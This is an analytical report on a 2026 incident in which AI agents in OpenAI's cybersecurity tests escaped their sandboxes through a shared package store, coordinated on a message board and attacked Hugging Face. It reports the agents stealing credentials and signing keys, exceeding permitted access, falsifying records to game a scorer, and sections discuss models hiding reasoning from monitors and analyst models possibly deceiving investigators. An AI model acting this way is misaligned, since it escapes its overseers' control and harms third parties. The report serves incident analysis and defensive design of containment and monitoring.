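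METR did not examine the staff's decisions, so almost everything known about them comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. What staff decided is therefore much clearer than why they decided it.

### Late May: one team notices the board

On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents going online without permission. The company does not say which team this was or whether it told anyone else. Nobody may have deliberately decided to let the activity continue.

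Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known about the internet access since late May. One team certainly had, but the people who led the company's response in July were apparently unaware of the board, so the knowledge had not reached everyone who needed it.

Acting in May could have prevented the most harm. Agents did not gain administrator access to the store until a month later, so OpenAI would have had little damage to repair. OpenAI was also training new research models in May and June, including the internal model that later led the attack. Closing the board and the route to the internet would have given that model fewer chances to learn that improvised channels could help it pass. The model might still have developed a habit of cooperating by using the official collaboration tool, so closing them would have made the July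 attack less likely but still possible.

### 27 June: staff find the cause and let the test continue

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for network connections that will respond, in its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

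This decision is hard to blame on poor monitoring, because the tool worked and the responders correctly identified what was happening. They seem to have misjudged how serious it was, possibly because a port sweep did not look alarming in a test of hacking skill. They may also have seen only part of the problem. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the previous evening, but OpenAI's account mentions staff finding evidence of this only in July.

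Ending the test on 27 June would probably have stopped agents from running their own commands on the store, which they first did on 29 June. It might also have prevented the breakdown on 4 July. Ending the test alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from tests that OpenAI launched later. OpenAI would also have had to respond to the alert by finding out how isolated agents had managed to communicate, and fix the problem in the ten days before it launched more of them.

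### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair and a restart

When the store broke down, another alert led responders to look more closely. They found an unauthorised user account, new sections of the store, and add-on software that could run commands. OpenAI now knew that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store.

Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt store online at 01:16 the next morning. They removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restricted the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the software. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

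OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for this response. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI does not explain why neither discovery reached the leaders.

The missing information probably affected what the leaders tried to fix. OpenAI promptly closed the flaw and cancelled the stolen access, as a break-in requires. If the leaders had known that agents were teaching one another how to break in, they would have had a reason to ask what the next group of agents would do. The new agents still had impossible tasks and a store they could all write to. They didn't need the shared login, because the rebuilt store let them create folders without one.

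Three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but another succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the store had come back online.

OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls the decision to let the models continue training "utterly insane". The case against resuming the cybersecurity tests is easier to make, because the attackers came from ExploitGym runs launched on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it had replaced the store with one that agents could not write to, those runs could not have used it to organise the attack. A longer pause without that change might only have delayed the attack.

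### 8 to 20 July: no alert until the attack was over

OpenAI's chronology contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, so nobody at OpenAI ignored a warning about the agents while they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company did not learn of the breach until about a week afterwards. The argument that people failed to respond therefore applies to the preparations but cannot explain why the attack itself went unnoticed. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have been most useful during those days.

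Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving permissions for the package store. Staff had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face. They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and the delay harmed OpenAI itself. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Just over an hour later, agents took full control of a machine running the package store.

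Pausing every cybersecurity test within 30 minutes of the alert could have prevented both. A narrower order to stop "the affected test" would have been difficult to carry out immediately, because staff first had to trace the alert to ExploitGym.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account that agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already discovered the theft and replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its evidence. These findings linked the theft to the agents, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

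### Why the warnings did not add up

By early July, different people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the takeover of the store. Together, these discoveries showed that agents were cooperating to escape their sandboxes, but each could look like a smaller problem on its own. A security engineer might see a compromised server that needs rebuilding, and a researcher might see a model with an odd habit that needs more training, without either concluding that all the tests should stop.

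OpenAI partly accepts this explanation. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. Its new procedure will specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the earlier signals.

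OpenAI has said that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open whether that response would have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a stronger claim to the company.

Some critics trace the problem to OpenAI's priorities. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who say that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. One source also said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's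 production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

This is weak evidence about the July incident, because the employees mainly feared that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology. A warning reported by the Financial Times is more relevant. According to The Stack, the newspaper found that after models escaped their environments in tests, someone warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a runaway hacking incident.

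The speed of the July restart fits the theory that OpenAI put research first, but it also fits the simpler explanation that staff believed they had found and fixed the flaw.

### What the agents should not have been able to reach

Good containment would have mattered even if all the staff had misread the warnings. OpenAI was working on containment. On 1 July, four days after the on-call staff let the test continue, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on how to build sandboxes for agents. The Stack reports that he warned of models trying to take over a machine in an "overzealous" attempt to help.

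Bhardwaj recommended running each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Ordinary containers on one computer share its kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may gain control of the whole computer. An agent that takes over a microVM's kernel still has to break through the software that separates the microVM from the physical machine. OpenAI required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment only after the incident, which suggests that some of that work had run without them.

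Even a much stronger sandbox would not have closed the route through the package store. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package store, which OpenAI had given it access to and which had its own internet connection.

Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta before co-founding a security start-up, told Scientific American that OpenAI probably should have found a way to "air gap" the tests, meaning to run them on systems with no connection to outside networks. He acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

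Agents can get software packages without a live internet connection. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, proposes that an agent should ask a person or another agent for a package, who would then put it in a read-only location. Keirstead works for a vendor and has a commercial interest in the subject, but his proposal does not require a particular product. It would have removed the agents' route to the internet, and because they could not have written to the location, they could not have used it as a message board.

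### Why separation matters as much as extra barriers

OpenAI now wants several independent barriers, since any one may fail. It plans separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider group of computers, and designs both assuming that agents may take over a whole machine or service. This is standard security practice, but a population of agents that share their discoveries weakens the protection.

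Suppose that agents have to get past three barriers, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating any one of them, and that 20,000 agents try. If they cannot share anything, a single agent has to defeat all three. The chance that at least one succeeds is about

20,000 × (1/10,000)^3 = 1 in 50 million

If they can share, it is enough for some agent to defeat each barrier and tell the others how. The chance is then

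(1 − 0.9999^20,000)^3 ≈ 0.65

These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation is valid only if success against one barrier does not affect the chance of success against another. But they show why critics want separate services and credentials for each run, because three barriers that are almost impossible for isolated agents to pass may give little protection against agents that share a message board.

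Separate credentials would also let staff see which run made a request and cancel that run's access without disrupting the others. They work only if the service refuses requests without credentials, and the rebuilt store sometimes accepted them.

### Records that agents cannot change

Agents also need to leave a trustworthy record of what they did. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that this record should be append-only, meaning that programs can add to it but not change existing entries, and that OpenAI should keep it outside the agents' reach. Otherwise investigators may rely on a history that the agents have edited. If OpenAI is right that the July agents' tampering did not affect the logs its monitors use, it already had part of what Haldar recommends.

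Haldar also asks why ordinary monitoring of network traffic didn't expose the agents. Whether it could have done so would have depended on where OpenAI placed it. Traffic leaving a sandbox would mostly have shown an agent contacting the package store, which it had permission to do. Traffic leaving the store would have been more revealing, because a package store has little reason to contact a website for taking screenshots. The theft of the security tool's credentials on 19 July is another reason to keep monitoring systems well separated from the systems they watch.

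Haldar concludes that the incident was more a failure of basic engineering than of alignment, but Mowshowitz faults OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly "prosaic". Haldar's argument is stronger for the July attack, because the agents depended on a shared service that OpenAI could have removed. It is less reassuring about future agents, which may be able to escape much better systems.

### Access, unknown flaws and hindsight

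One defence of OpenAI is that useful agents need some outside access, whether to packages or the web. Saxe criticised the containment but called the testing itself "totally normal" and said people in the field had been doing it for years. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, was only a little harsher, calling it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agent get so far.

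OpenAI can also point out that agents found several flaws in the package store that nobody had known about. It could not have repaired those flaws in advance, and a different product might have had flaws of its own. This is a good defence of the situation in June. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that agents could find and exploit an unknown flaw in this software, and it gave the next agents a rebuilt copy of it. The defence also does not cover the machine that agents took over on 19 July using a flaw that was already public.

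Hindsight is a more serious problem for the critics. Anyone who knows about the attack can see why a port sweep and a few odd messages mattered, but the staff on duty in June may have been handling many harmless alerts. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it received or how often similar ones were harmless, so outsiders cannot fairly judge how bad the June decision was. The decision to resume in July is easier to criticise, since an unexplained administrator account is alarming even without hindsight.

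The critics' best reply is that complete isolation was feasible for this test, though it may not be for other agents. ExploitGym gives agents a fixed set of programs with known flaws, so OpenAI could have chosen the necessary tools and packages beforehand. OpenAI never intended these agents to use the internet, so removing the hidden route would not have taken away any access it wanted them to have.

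A sandbox can't be completely isolated if the model that controls the agent runs on computers outside it, because commands have to enter and results have to come out. OpenAI could have limited the connection to those two purposes, or put the model's computers inside the air gap as well, which would presumably have cost much more. Either arrangement would have been far safer than a shared store with internet access, and less would have depended on the monitor. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that the test appeared to have been neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

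### The authority and the duty to stop

On 27 June, OpenAI had a genuine alert and a correct explanation of its cause, but the test continued. If the new monitor had paged the same staff on 8 July under the same rules, they could have given the same advice. They might have reacted more strongly to agents' written plans than to a port sweep, so a better monitor could have helped. But an alert can prevent loss of control only if someone has the authority and the duty to stop the run.

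An on-call engineer who has the authority to stop a run, but no duty to, must justify interrupting expensive research because something looks strange. A duty to stop shifts the burden of justification to the people who want to continue. The 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI has since adopted imposes this duty for severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitor. The rule would have changed the outcome in June only if it had also covered alerts from network security tools.

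The same duty has to apply to restarts. OpenAI had taken the compromised store offline by the end of 5 July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started work only after staff let the tests resume.

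## The case that monitoring will not keep up with large groups of agents

A duty to stop is useful only while staff can rely on the alerts. In July the agents would have been easy to monitor, because hundreds of them were involved and they wrote down what they were doing. Some critics accept this but still expect monitoring to become less effective, because groups of agents are growing and the newest models' reasoning reveals less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, says there is a "very high" chance that within a year, reading models' reasoning will no longer do what developers rely on it to do.

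OpenAI has measured how much its models' reasoning reveals, but mostly for one agent at a time. The worry about group size is therefore based more on arithmetic and the records from July.

### What a single transcript leaves out

On the evening of 11 July, an agent read four files containing data that other agents had extracted from Hugging Face's production machines. The files were in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that this agent did not enter the machines itself. Reading public data is ordinary behaviour, so a monitor that checked only this agent's actions would have had little reason to flag them. To detect the problem, it would have had to connect those actions with what other agents had done earlier.

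Agents also reported their container restarts on the board, and one built a program that did this automatically. METR counted about 1,500 automatic entries for tracking restarts by the end of 13 July. Each entry looks like routine engineering, but together they gave the group a way to study the restarts, which some agents hoped would erase parts of their transcripts.

Even the investigators, who knew what they were looking for, found individual messages hard to understand and had to trace them to the agents that wrote and read them. After an exhaustive search of the transcripts, METR's AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them to put events from different runs in order. A live monitor would have the time of each action and would not need to estimate it.

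None of this would have decided the outcome in July, because many agents described the attack openly and a monitor could have caught them one at a time. It would matter more in a group where each agent knew only its own small part of an attack.

### Signals from the whole population

Monitors can also look for unusual behavior that appears in many runs at once. The table lists five such signals, with examples from METR's findings. Each signal has an innocent explanation too, so none proves misconduct.

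| Signal | Example from July | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs write to one place | 76 agents posted 1,953 messages within six hours of the main board's first message | A shared tool that agents are supposed to use |
| Runs repeat the same phrases | Messages on the board began with the same two letters | Copies of one model tend to use similar wording |
| The same files turn up in unrelated runs | Agents posted about 5,200 files, including tools that others copied | Many tasks need the same package |
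| Runs turn to the same outside target | The share of established agents working on Hugging Face rose from about a fifth to over 90 per cent | Related tasks need the same website |
| Runs stop together | Seven of the board's agents stopped within five minutes on 9 July, when no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four | A computer fault |

Counting can give a clear warning even when nobody understands the messages. Suppose an ordinary run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a folder in the package store. Among 20,000 runs, we would expect two to do so. If the runs act independently, ten or more will do so by chance in only about 0.005 per cent of such series, so an alarm set at ten would almost never go off by accident. The July board went well beyond that threshold, passing 50 agents within three hours.

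OpenAI chose the first batch of transcripts for the investigators by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, and that batch covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the last batch, it searched for the board's location together with the two letters that began each message, and coverage rose to a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board. The comparison is not quite fair, because the last batch was about four times as large and OpenAI already knew which letters to search for. Still, it is some evidence that a simple search for a shared habit can find most of a group that a search for individual misdeeds largely misses.

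The store also looked abnormal. The part that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, most of which were not messages. METR's impression from an initial inspection is that less than 5 per cent of those other entries came from ordinary use. The total comes from a copy OpenAI made on 20 July, so it does not show how early anyone could have noticed the problem.

Population signals also have weaknesses. Staff have to know what normal activity looks like, and a new software release can make thousands of honest agents do something unusual on the same day. Agents can also spread their messages across several places. The July agents used other parts of the store and some outside services, although the main board carried the great majority of their messages. A company can count only the runs it can see, so a group with members at several companies could look small to each one.

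OpenAI plans to adopt some of these methods. It is adding checks on the volume of traffic over approved network connections, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. Decoys can work even when no one knows what the group is planning, but only if an agent comes across one.

### False alarms in small and large groups

Reading each run separately creates a different problem when bad runs are rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company launches 20,000 runs, and its monitor catches half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. The table gives the expected results.

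| Bad runs | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or 3 | about 200 | about 1 per cent |
| 53 | 26 or 27 | about 199 | about 12 per cent |
| 1,200 | 600 | 188 | about 76 per cent |

With five bad runs, the monitor has a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one. But staff would have to find two or three true alerts among about 200 false ones. If one team spent 30 minutes on each alert and the true ones were scattered at random, it would take the team 25 to 34 hours on average to reach the first, after dismissing dozens of false alerts in a row.

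With 1,200 bad runs, the first alert that staff open is probably real. So a large group is easier to notice than a small one, but staff can prevent the most harm while the group is still small. The middle row matches the main board after three hours, and even then only about one alert in eight or nine would be real.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's second monitoring system flags only one or two transcripts per thousand, and a false-alarm rate that low would produce 20 to 40 false alerts instead of 200. Tests of hacking skill would probably produce more false alerts.

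Combining alerts would help whatever the rate. If about 26 of the alerts in the middle row involved the same folder and the other 199 had nothing in common, staff could start with the 26. A monitor that reads runs separately can produce the alerts, but someone or something still has to compare them.

### Why shared blind spots matter

More agents should also mean more chances to catch one, which is why even a poor monitor would probably have flagged one of the first 53. That conclusion treats each miss as independent of the others. Under the same assumption, the chance that a monitor with a 50 per cent catch rate misses 50 bad agents in a row is

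0.5^50 ≈ 9 × 10^−16

or less than one in a quadrillion.

Now suppose that all 50 agents misbehave in exactly the same way, and that the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of recognising this behaviour. It then catches all 50 agents half the time and none of them the other half. The average catch rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so a company that measured only this rate could not tell how well the monitor would protect it against a group.

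Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. If *b* is the chance of a blind spot that covers the whole group, and *m* is the chance of missing each agent when there is no such blind spot, the chance of missing all *n* agents is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*^*n*

As the group grows, the term containing *m* shrinks towards zero, leaving *b*. If *b* is 10 per cent, a group of 500 goes unnoticed about as often as a group of 50.

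Several things could make *b* large. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, and a monitor built on a related model might share that model's mistaken assumptions and accept the same bad justifications. Agents that communicate can also copy one another, so behaviour that the monitor misses in one run can spread to many others.

In the July incident, OpenAI was not running its monitor on the ExploitGym tests, so the monitor would have missed the activity whether there was one agent or 1,200. Better coverage removes that blind spot, but not those that come from misunderstanding what agents do. A second monitor that fails for different reasons would help with those. If each monitor had a 10 per cent chance of a group-wide blind spot and these were independent, both would fail together only 1 per cent of the time. An alarm that counts folders is a better second monitor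 than another language model, because it doesn't rely on interpreting what agents write.

### What it took to read the July records

Once an alert turns out to be real, somebody has to work out what the agents did. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. This includes repeated analyses and work on the board's messages, so reading each transcript once would cost less.

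Companies could not afford to investigate every suspicious case this way. Anthropic's system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and investigating all of them at $300 each would cost about $30 million a week. Most flagged transcripts are probably much shorter than the July transcripts, though, which often ran to many millions of tokens. Routine monitoring is also far cheaper than an investigation, so cost mainly limits how many cases a company can examine closely.

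Processing limits also slowed the investigators. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. It had to turn off its filters against dangerous cyber activity for them, because the filters interfered with reading transcripts about hacking.

The analysts were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to accept it without checking the underlying transcripts. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. METR lists three reasons to be cautious about what the analysts reported:

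- They made errors, and METR expects that it has not caught them all. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Their biases may have influenced the investigators. Sol's habit of adopting the viewpoint of the agents it studied could also make their teamwork look more impressive than it was.
- They could have deceived the investigators. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this might encourage it to collude again. METR is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

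METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have read so much material in the time available. Better instructions improved the analysts' work somewhat, and a monitor trained for the job should do better than a general-purpose model. The problem of trust would remain if the monitor came from the same model family as the agents it was monitoring.

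The analysts' findings also depended on what the investigators asked them to look for. A general search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their records. METR did not run a search designed for this until its third visit, when it found falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The known cases were small tests aimed at the scorer, and OpenAI says its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected.

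If OpenAI is right, a live monitor would have had an accurate record even where the investigators did not. It would still have had the same difficulty with searches, because a company has to decide in advance which kinds of misconduct its monitor should look for. A large group of agents that tries many approaches is more likely to find one the company didn't include.

### Models' reasoning is becoming harder to read

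The investigation relied on reading the agents' chains of thought. Greenblatt wrote that losing access to them would have greatly hampered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

Researchers have long known that this openness might not last. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated their plans plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. The company therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on models' written reasoning. Later that year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

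GPT-6 Astra then showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to OpenAI, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information a model's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves.

One group of tests, covering more than 13,000 tasks, measured whether models could change their reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some other tests, Astra wrote much less after learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

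OpenAI says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. Such tests are better evidence that a model can control its reasoning than that it is inclined to hide it. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and says this suggests that evasion may mostly work on tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

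In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many serious misconduct flags as Sol. This is encouraging, but a model that reveals less may also trigger fewer flags. In AISI's tests, however, Financial Express reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol. Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning before it went beyond them, so a monitor would still have had evidence to detect.

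Tests that tell a model to evade its monitor are relevant to populations of agents because other agents could give the same instruction. The July agents accepted assignments from strangers, and a single message advising others to hide their reasoning could reach hundreds of agents. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. Sol and the internal model may have been less able to do it, or it may not have occurred to them.

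Commercial pressure could make the trend continue. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, OpenAI's research traced the decline partly to more capable models, which need to write down fewer steps, and partly to choices about design, training and computing costs. A smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power, and a company that runs thousands of agents pays for the extra computing on each one.

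Press reports claimed that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly and can do more of its work before writing anything. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the original report confused but did not give details. According to Fortune (2026), some safety researchers were most worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

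OpenAI's Pachocki called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or evade monitors (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. But he accepts that monitors able to see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

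The research that Inc. Russia describes is another reason for caution about the trend, because in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Models' reasoning is becoming harder to read, but nobody yet knows how quickly this will cause monitors to miss misconduct.

### Whether more agents make the monitor's job easier

The best reply to the pessimists is that groups have to coordinate, which usually leaves traces. The July agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in one place. Other agents had to be able to read those messages, and a monitor could have read or at least counted them, even if the agents' chains of thought had been blank. Each new member added more traffic and another chance of a mistake.

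This reply is persuasive for groups like the one in July, but weaker for agents that cooperate without sending messages, as pricing algorithms may do when they keep prices high. Copies of one model that face the same obstacle might all reach the same bad idea independently. Their actions would still form a pattern, but monitors would have no message board to find. METR's Ajeya Cotra also expects agents to be much more capable within six months, so monitoring that works on the July agents may not work for long.

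Researchers could test which side is right by running many closed series of 5, 50 or 500 agents in which they know which agents are misbehaving. They would compare a monitor that reads each run separately with one that also compares runs, setting both to produce the same number of false alarms. They would record how often each monitor missed every bad agent in a series and how long staff took to reach the first true alert.

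If more agents mean more chances to detect misconduct, complete misses should nearly disappear as the groups grow. If the rate of complete misses levels off instead, that level is the size of the shared blind spot. Thirty series would probably reveal a shared blind spot of 10 per cent, because the chance of seeing no complete miss would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. But each series would need a different kind of misconduct, since repeating one kind would only retest the same blind spot. Running the experiment with Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would also show how much the decline in readable reasoning matters when agents act in groups.

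The July records cannot replace this experiment. They cover about 1,200 agents, but those agents shared a test, a message board and, mostly, a model, so they count as a single series for measuring shared blind spots.

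## What it takes to shut down a population of agents

To stop one program, someone has to find it and close it. A population of agents is harder to stop, because its members may be running in several tests and on more than one model, and the accounts and programs they create can outlast their runs. OpenAI's staff began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Ten days later, they were still finding versions of the model family that was behind most of the attack.

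### Six jobs in one shutdown

Responders have to do six things, and skipping any of them can leave the agents, or later ones, with a way to continue. The table's examples come from records that OpenAI and METR published.

| Job | What can happen without it | Example from July |
|---|---|---|
| Find every run | Agents that nobody knows about keep working | Staff had to trace the 19 July alert to ExploitGym before they could stop the runs behind it |
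| End the runs | The remaining agents use what the others learned | Agents copied Hugging Face's private source code after all the main coordinators had stopped |
| Cut connections | Programs on outside machines keep receiving instructions | Agents left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset for new commands every few seconds |
| Revoke credentials | Other agents, or people, can use them | Agents obtained access passes to the package store that were valid for a year |
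| Remove what the agents left | Later agents start where earlier ones finished | Agents on a different model found a stolen key in the store |
| Secure the model | Someone can launch more agents with the same habits | A further version from the internal model's family turned up on 29 July |

Responders also need to keep evidence, which can conflict with cleaning up quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI both copied the part of the store that held the main message board and disabled the sections that agents had used for messages. METR's account of what the agents told one another depends heavily on that copy.

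### The key that agents left behind

The package store accepted any login digitally signed with its secret key, so anyone who had the key could create administrator logins. Agents stole a signing key on 13 July. OpenAI later found that agents had left key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for making logins in areas of the store that anyone could read without logging in.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found this material and made themselves administrators. They ran on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. They used their administrator access to take control of a wider group of machines and create public connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research systems to internet traffic.

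Ending every run involved in the 13 July theft and deleting the accounts those agents had made would not have been enough, because anyone with the stolen signing key could make another account. OpenAI's responders had to make the key useless. Agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site, so even wiping the store would have left a copy there.

The group's knowledge had outlasted the agents that discovered it. An agent can lose its memory even during a run. METR notes that a container reset would return an agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board. That agent, or any other, could then read those messages and continue.

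Some of a group's memory may also be in the model. Agents lost access to the first message board when OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, yet they started another within three days, perhaps because the internal model had learned the idea in training. Responders can delete agents' notes, but a habit learned in training will remain until someone retrains the model or stops using it.

### OpenAI's response from 19 to 29 July

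OpenAI's responders began with the tests, and started ending ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. By the next day, the company had blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in its research environment. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July, responders ended 6 workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories, the sections of the package store that agents had used for messages.

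Ending the runs was not enough, because an account that one agent had created could still have given an agent administrator access, whether or not its creator was running. The agent created the account at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping runs.

Next, OpenAI restricted network connections, initially by denying all outbound access to work in the affected environment. It deleted private links to the service through which some agents reached the web, and stopped anyone from creating new connections open to the internet. It blocked access to the package store, then removed the store from the environment. It also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding takes longer than removing known problems, but it doesn't depend on responders finding every change the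 agents made.

The model took longest to secure. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the internal model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the internal model and models developed from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family. Few people or programs had been using it, which may be why staff missed it.

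These dates are hard to reconcile, because if all the family's work had stopped by 23 July, little should have been left to stop two days later. The first report may have covered only the work that staff knew about, or the later order may have extended to derivatives that the first had left out. OpenAI does not explain this or say whether agents running on the last checkpoint had misbehaved. Although OpenAI built the model, it took six more days to find a remaining version after staff had reported the family shut down.

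Developers save many checkpoints during training, and researchers may copy them to several places. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Models derived from these checkpoints may be harder to trace. METR did not investigate whether the internal model would eventually have influenced public products, for example by generating training data for other models. A model trained on such data could acquire some of the same behaviors, and restricting access to the original weights would not affect it.

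OpenAI was more careful about restarting than it had been in early July. It kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume. It now decides separately whether to allow each type of work, and sets conditions on network access, instructions and monitoring.

### Who could stop the agents

The attack had already weakened once before anyone deliberately intervened. On 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended together, for reasons METR could not establish, but the remaining agents continued the attack. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can't have ended the runs in response. The sudden loss of runs shows that the agents depended on systems OpenAI controlled, and that ending runs could remove all the main coordinators almost at once.

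Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it could not end any of their runs. Three days after cutting them off, it still didn't know which model they used. It closed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, and then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. According to noze, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so the cut may not have taken effect everywhere at once.

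That ended the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents kept running. The copy of the message board contains entries dated as late as 19 July, and by then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Only OpenAI could end all the runs, and it did not start doing so until more than six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know what they were doing, and Hugging Face, which knew about the attack, did not know whose agents were responsible.

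OpenAI also needed help from others. It had to ask Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials, and some of the agents' files were in a stranger's account at an outside storage service. If the agents' requests had identified the company running them, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on 13 July. But these agents sent much of their traffic through other people's services, which could have hidden that information.

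### Faster stops and the cost of false ones

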